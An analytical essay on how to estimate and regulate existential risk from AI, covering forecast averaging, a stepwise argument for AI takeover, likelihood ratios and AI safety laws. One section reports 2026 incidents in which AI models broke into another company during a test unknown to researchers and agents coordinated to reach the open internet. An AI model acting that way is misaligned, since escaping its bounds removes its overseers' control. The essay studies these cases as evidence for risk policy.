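In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at FRI, defends collecting the forecasts anyway. Economists have surveyed expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he wants a similar record of how beliefs about existential risk change and which policies people expect to help. The comparison supports his case only partly, because inflation forecasters find out every year how wrong they were. But FRI's panel also answers questions about the near future, which should help show whether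 its members understand AI progress. Accurate answers would be some reason to take their longer-term forecasts more seriously, but wouldn't prove that they can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

The better reply, as with climate policy, is that officials have to choose something, and if they leave companies free to build more capable systems, they are treating the risk as acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies work well when the measures have few downsides. They are less helpful for judging a proposal to delay AI by several years, which would be foolish if the risk is one in a million but may be sensible if it is 10%.

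### Why averaging matters

Suppose half the experts say 0.1% and half say 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is 1%:

√(0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01

A programme that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save 40 million lives in expectation if the average probability of extinction is 5.05%, and 8 million if it is 1%. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate as much as a fivefold disagreement about how well the programme works.

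The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two groups is right and an official thinks each is equally likely to be. The official then sees a 50% chance that the risk is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, which gives an overall risk of 5.05%. The geometric mean makes more sense if every expert is judging the same evidence with some error, and the errors tend to multiply or divide the true figure rather than add to or subtract from it.

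Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean can go badly wrong. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 90%, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, and that one answer accounts for nine-tenths of it. The geometric mean stays at about 0.11%. But if the cautious half in the first example had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1% to 0.1%, even though few people can tell 0.001% from 0.1%. The arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some of AI Impacts' respondents did answer zero.

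When forecasters roughly agree, the method used to average their estimates makes little difference. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, pooled six estimates of the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people within ten years. The estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, with a geometric mean of 22% and an arithmetic mean of 23%. Samotsvety could also check them against history, because four such pandemics in a century imply a chance of about 34% per decade.

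Averaging also treats the answers as independent evidence, which they may not be. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys. Their agreement adds almost nothing to the surveys. Human experts who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues may have a milder form of this problem.

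### Doubts about the argument for danger

Some people estimate the probability by breaking the argument into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six: (1) companies will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control entirely; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

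If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is 26%. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and at 30% it is 0.07%. Writing out the steps shows where people disagree, but it doesn't tell them what probability to give each step. It can also miss other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the steps about power. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that the usefulness of power is not enough to show this. Money would help him achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the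 permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

He accepts that training can produce unwanted goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks that such cases come from simple systems and fall far short of what the argument requires, and that language models understand moral limits much better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why.

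He is right that usefulness alone does not show a drive for total power. The chat with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation but behave differently during a long task. By late 2026 there was direct evidence about whether models do this.

### Do the 2026 incidents count as evidence?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and that the researchers running the test hadn't known. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI and the independent research group METR later reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

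How far this should move an estimate depends on how much more likely such incidents were if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. Multiplying the original odds by that ratio gives the new odds. A 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99, so a finding three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of 3/102, or about 2.9%.

| Starting estimate | Evidence 1.5 times likelier | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
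|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |

People who worry about AI had long predicted that capable systems would ignore boundaries in pursuit of a task, and these systems did. That supports a likelihood ratio above one. But careless testing could also produce such incidents in a safe world, where developers learn from them and nothing worse follows. If the incidents had a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, the ratio is only 1.5. A sceptic who had thought them very unlikely in a safe world should raise her estimate of the danger by more.

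The incidents weaken Thorstad's suggestion that moral understanding will keep systems within limits, but they don't show systems seeking permanent power over humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of a path to extinction does not support the whole path, since the argument must also explain why people could not intervene, adapt or recover. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, questioned another step, telling Scripps News that an attempt to have AI design and build a deadly virus would more likely fail than succeed.

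Counting the incidents as independent evidence would be a mistake. If three findings were independent, and each were three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, they would raise that probability from 1% to 21%. But several break-ins during similar tests in the same few months probably share causes, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

People who start far apart also remain far apart after seeing the same evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an FRI project with 22 participants, in which the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That is equivalent to nearly five independent findings, each three times as likely if the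 danger is real.

The survey and panel figures above all predate the incidents, since the latest panel closed on 10 June. Several prominent researchers have given their views since. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list others. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, Geoffrey Irving about 50% with no stated date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly 70% within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't slow down together. These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample, because researchers with alarming estimates were more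 likely to speak up and journalists were more likely to quote them. The three percentages also aren't directly comparable, because they differ in time frame and conditions.

### Estimating losses from invented scenarios

Insurers have some practice in estimating losses from disasters that have not happened. Under the American terrorism insurance programme, the government has asked them what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the date, the wind and the affected district. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for AI.

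One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would start again. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that have occurred. Each round should move some catastrophes from the first group to the second. This addresses a problem that comes before deep uncertainty, because people can't assign a probability to an event they haven't imagined.

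In the simplest version of their model, disasters occur at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. Suppose the underwriters provide three scenarios.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a payment system | 1 in 20 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Attack on a national power grid | 1 in 200 | $100 billion | $500 million |
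| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 5,000 | $10 trillion | $2 billion |

If only the first scenario has ever happened, an analyst who relies on past losses will estimate $100 million a year instead of $2.6 billion. But more than three-quarters of the $2.6 billion comes from the scenario with the least evidence, so the process still has the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Structured scenarios do make the guesses easier to examine. An underwriter can ask who would have to do what for the power grid to fail, and which safeguards would stop them, but can ask little about a bare 5%. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. That seems wise, because vivid detail makes a story more convincing even though every added detail makes that exact story less likely. Carpenter and colleagues also think structured scenarios can calm excessive fears as well as reveal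 neglected dangers.

The method works for losses that somebody could survive and pay for. Underwriters can price the first two scenarios from repair bills and lost trade. Extinction would leave no insurer or claimant, so analysts would have to go back to putting a value on lives.

### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly avoided these disputes by defining the harm and describing its probability in words instead of numbers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,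 or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks and follow what they publish, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The final version drops that ban and largely adopts California's definitions. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

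The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an expected value calculation. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and companies that sign the code agree to estimate both for their most capable models, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". They then compare the result with limits they have set themselves.

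| | Size of harm | How much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer decides and publishes its approach |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | An "unreasonable" risk, with no figure |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number of deaths or sum of money | The developer sets its own limits |

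None of the three laws sets an acceptable probability or a discount rate, or requires developers to show that a model's expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The missing discount rate matters little, since the laws deal with models that companies are releasing now, but the missing probability matters more. Without it, a developer could reasonably call a 10% chance of killing 60 people material and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone negligible, even though the expected deaths are 6 and about 8,000 respectively. The single-incident rule can also exclude a large total harm, because a thousand separate accidents that each killed 40 people would all fall below California's threshold.

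These thresholds are also far below the catastrophes in the surveys. FRI's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurs, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then very roughly 16%. Many of these events would not count in California, because forecasters often expected them to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure, which are not on the state's list. Still, unlike extinction, harm on the scale the laws describe is likely enough that evidence about it may accumulate.

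### Proposals for numerical limits

Some researchers want a numerical threshold instead. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. By that standard, the experts in the 272-person study judged 18 of the 24 risks unacceptable.

A limit on each person's risk, like the Dutch one for floods, would be much stricter. FRI's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk of death is at least 1 in 15,000 a year, nearly seven times the Dutch limit. The superforecasters' 0.1% implies an annual risk of at least 1 in 45,000, still more than twice the limit.

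A regulator could not enforce such a limit the way Dutch officials do. Engineers can show how much safer raising a dike by 77 cm makes it, but no developer can show that a safety measure has cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.03%. A company required to report a number below a legal maximum would probably find an argument that produced one. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry, because separate limits for each company would fail in the same way that a threshold fails when agencies divide a risk among themselves.

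Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would decide what level of risk is acceptable and use it to help set limits on what a model can do before they must add safeguards. They would then rely mainly on those limits in daily decisions. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon much more easily than they can estimate the chance that somebody will use one. The estimated probability would still influence the limits, but an error in it would do less damage than if it alone determined whether a model could be released.
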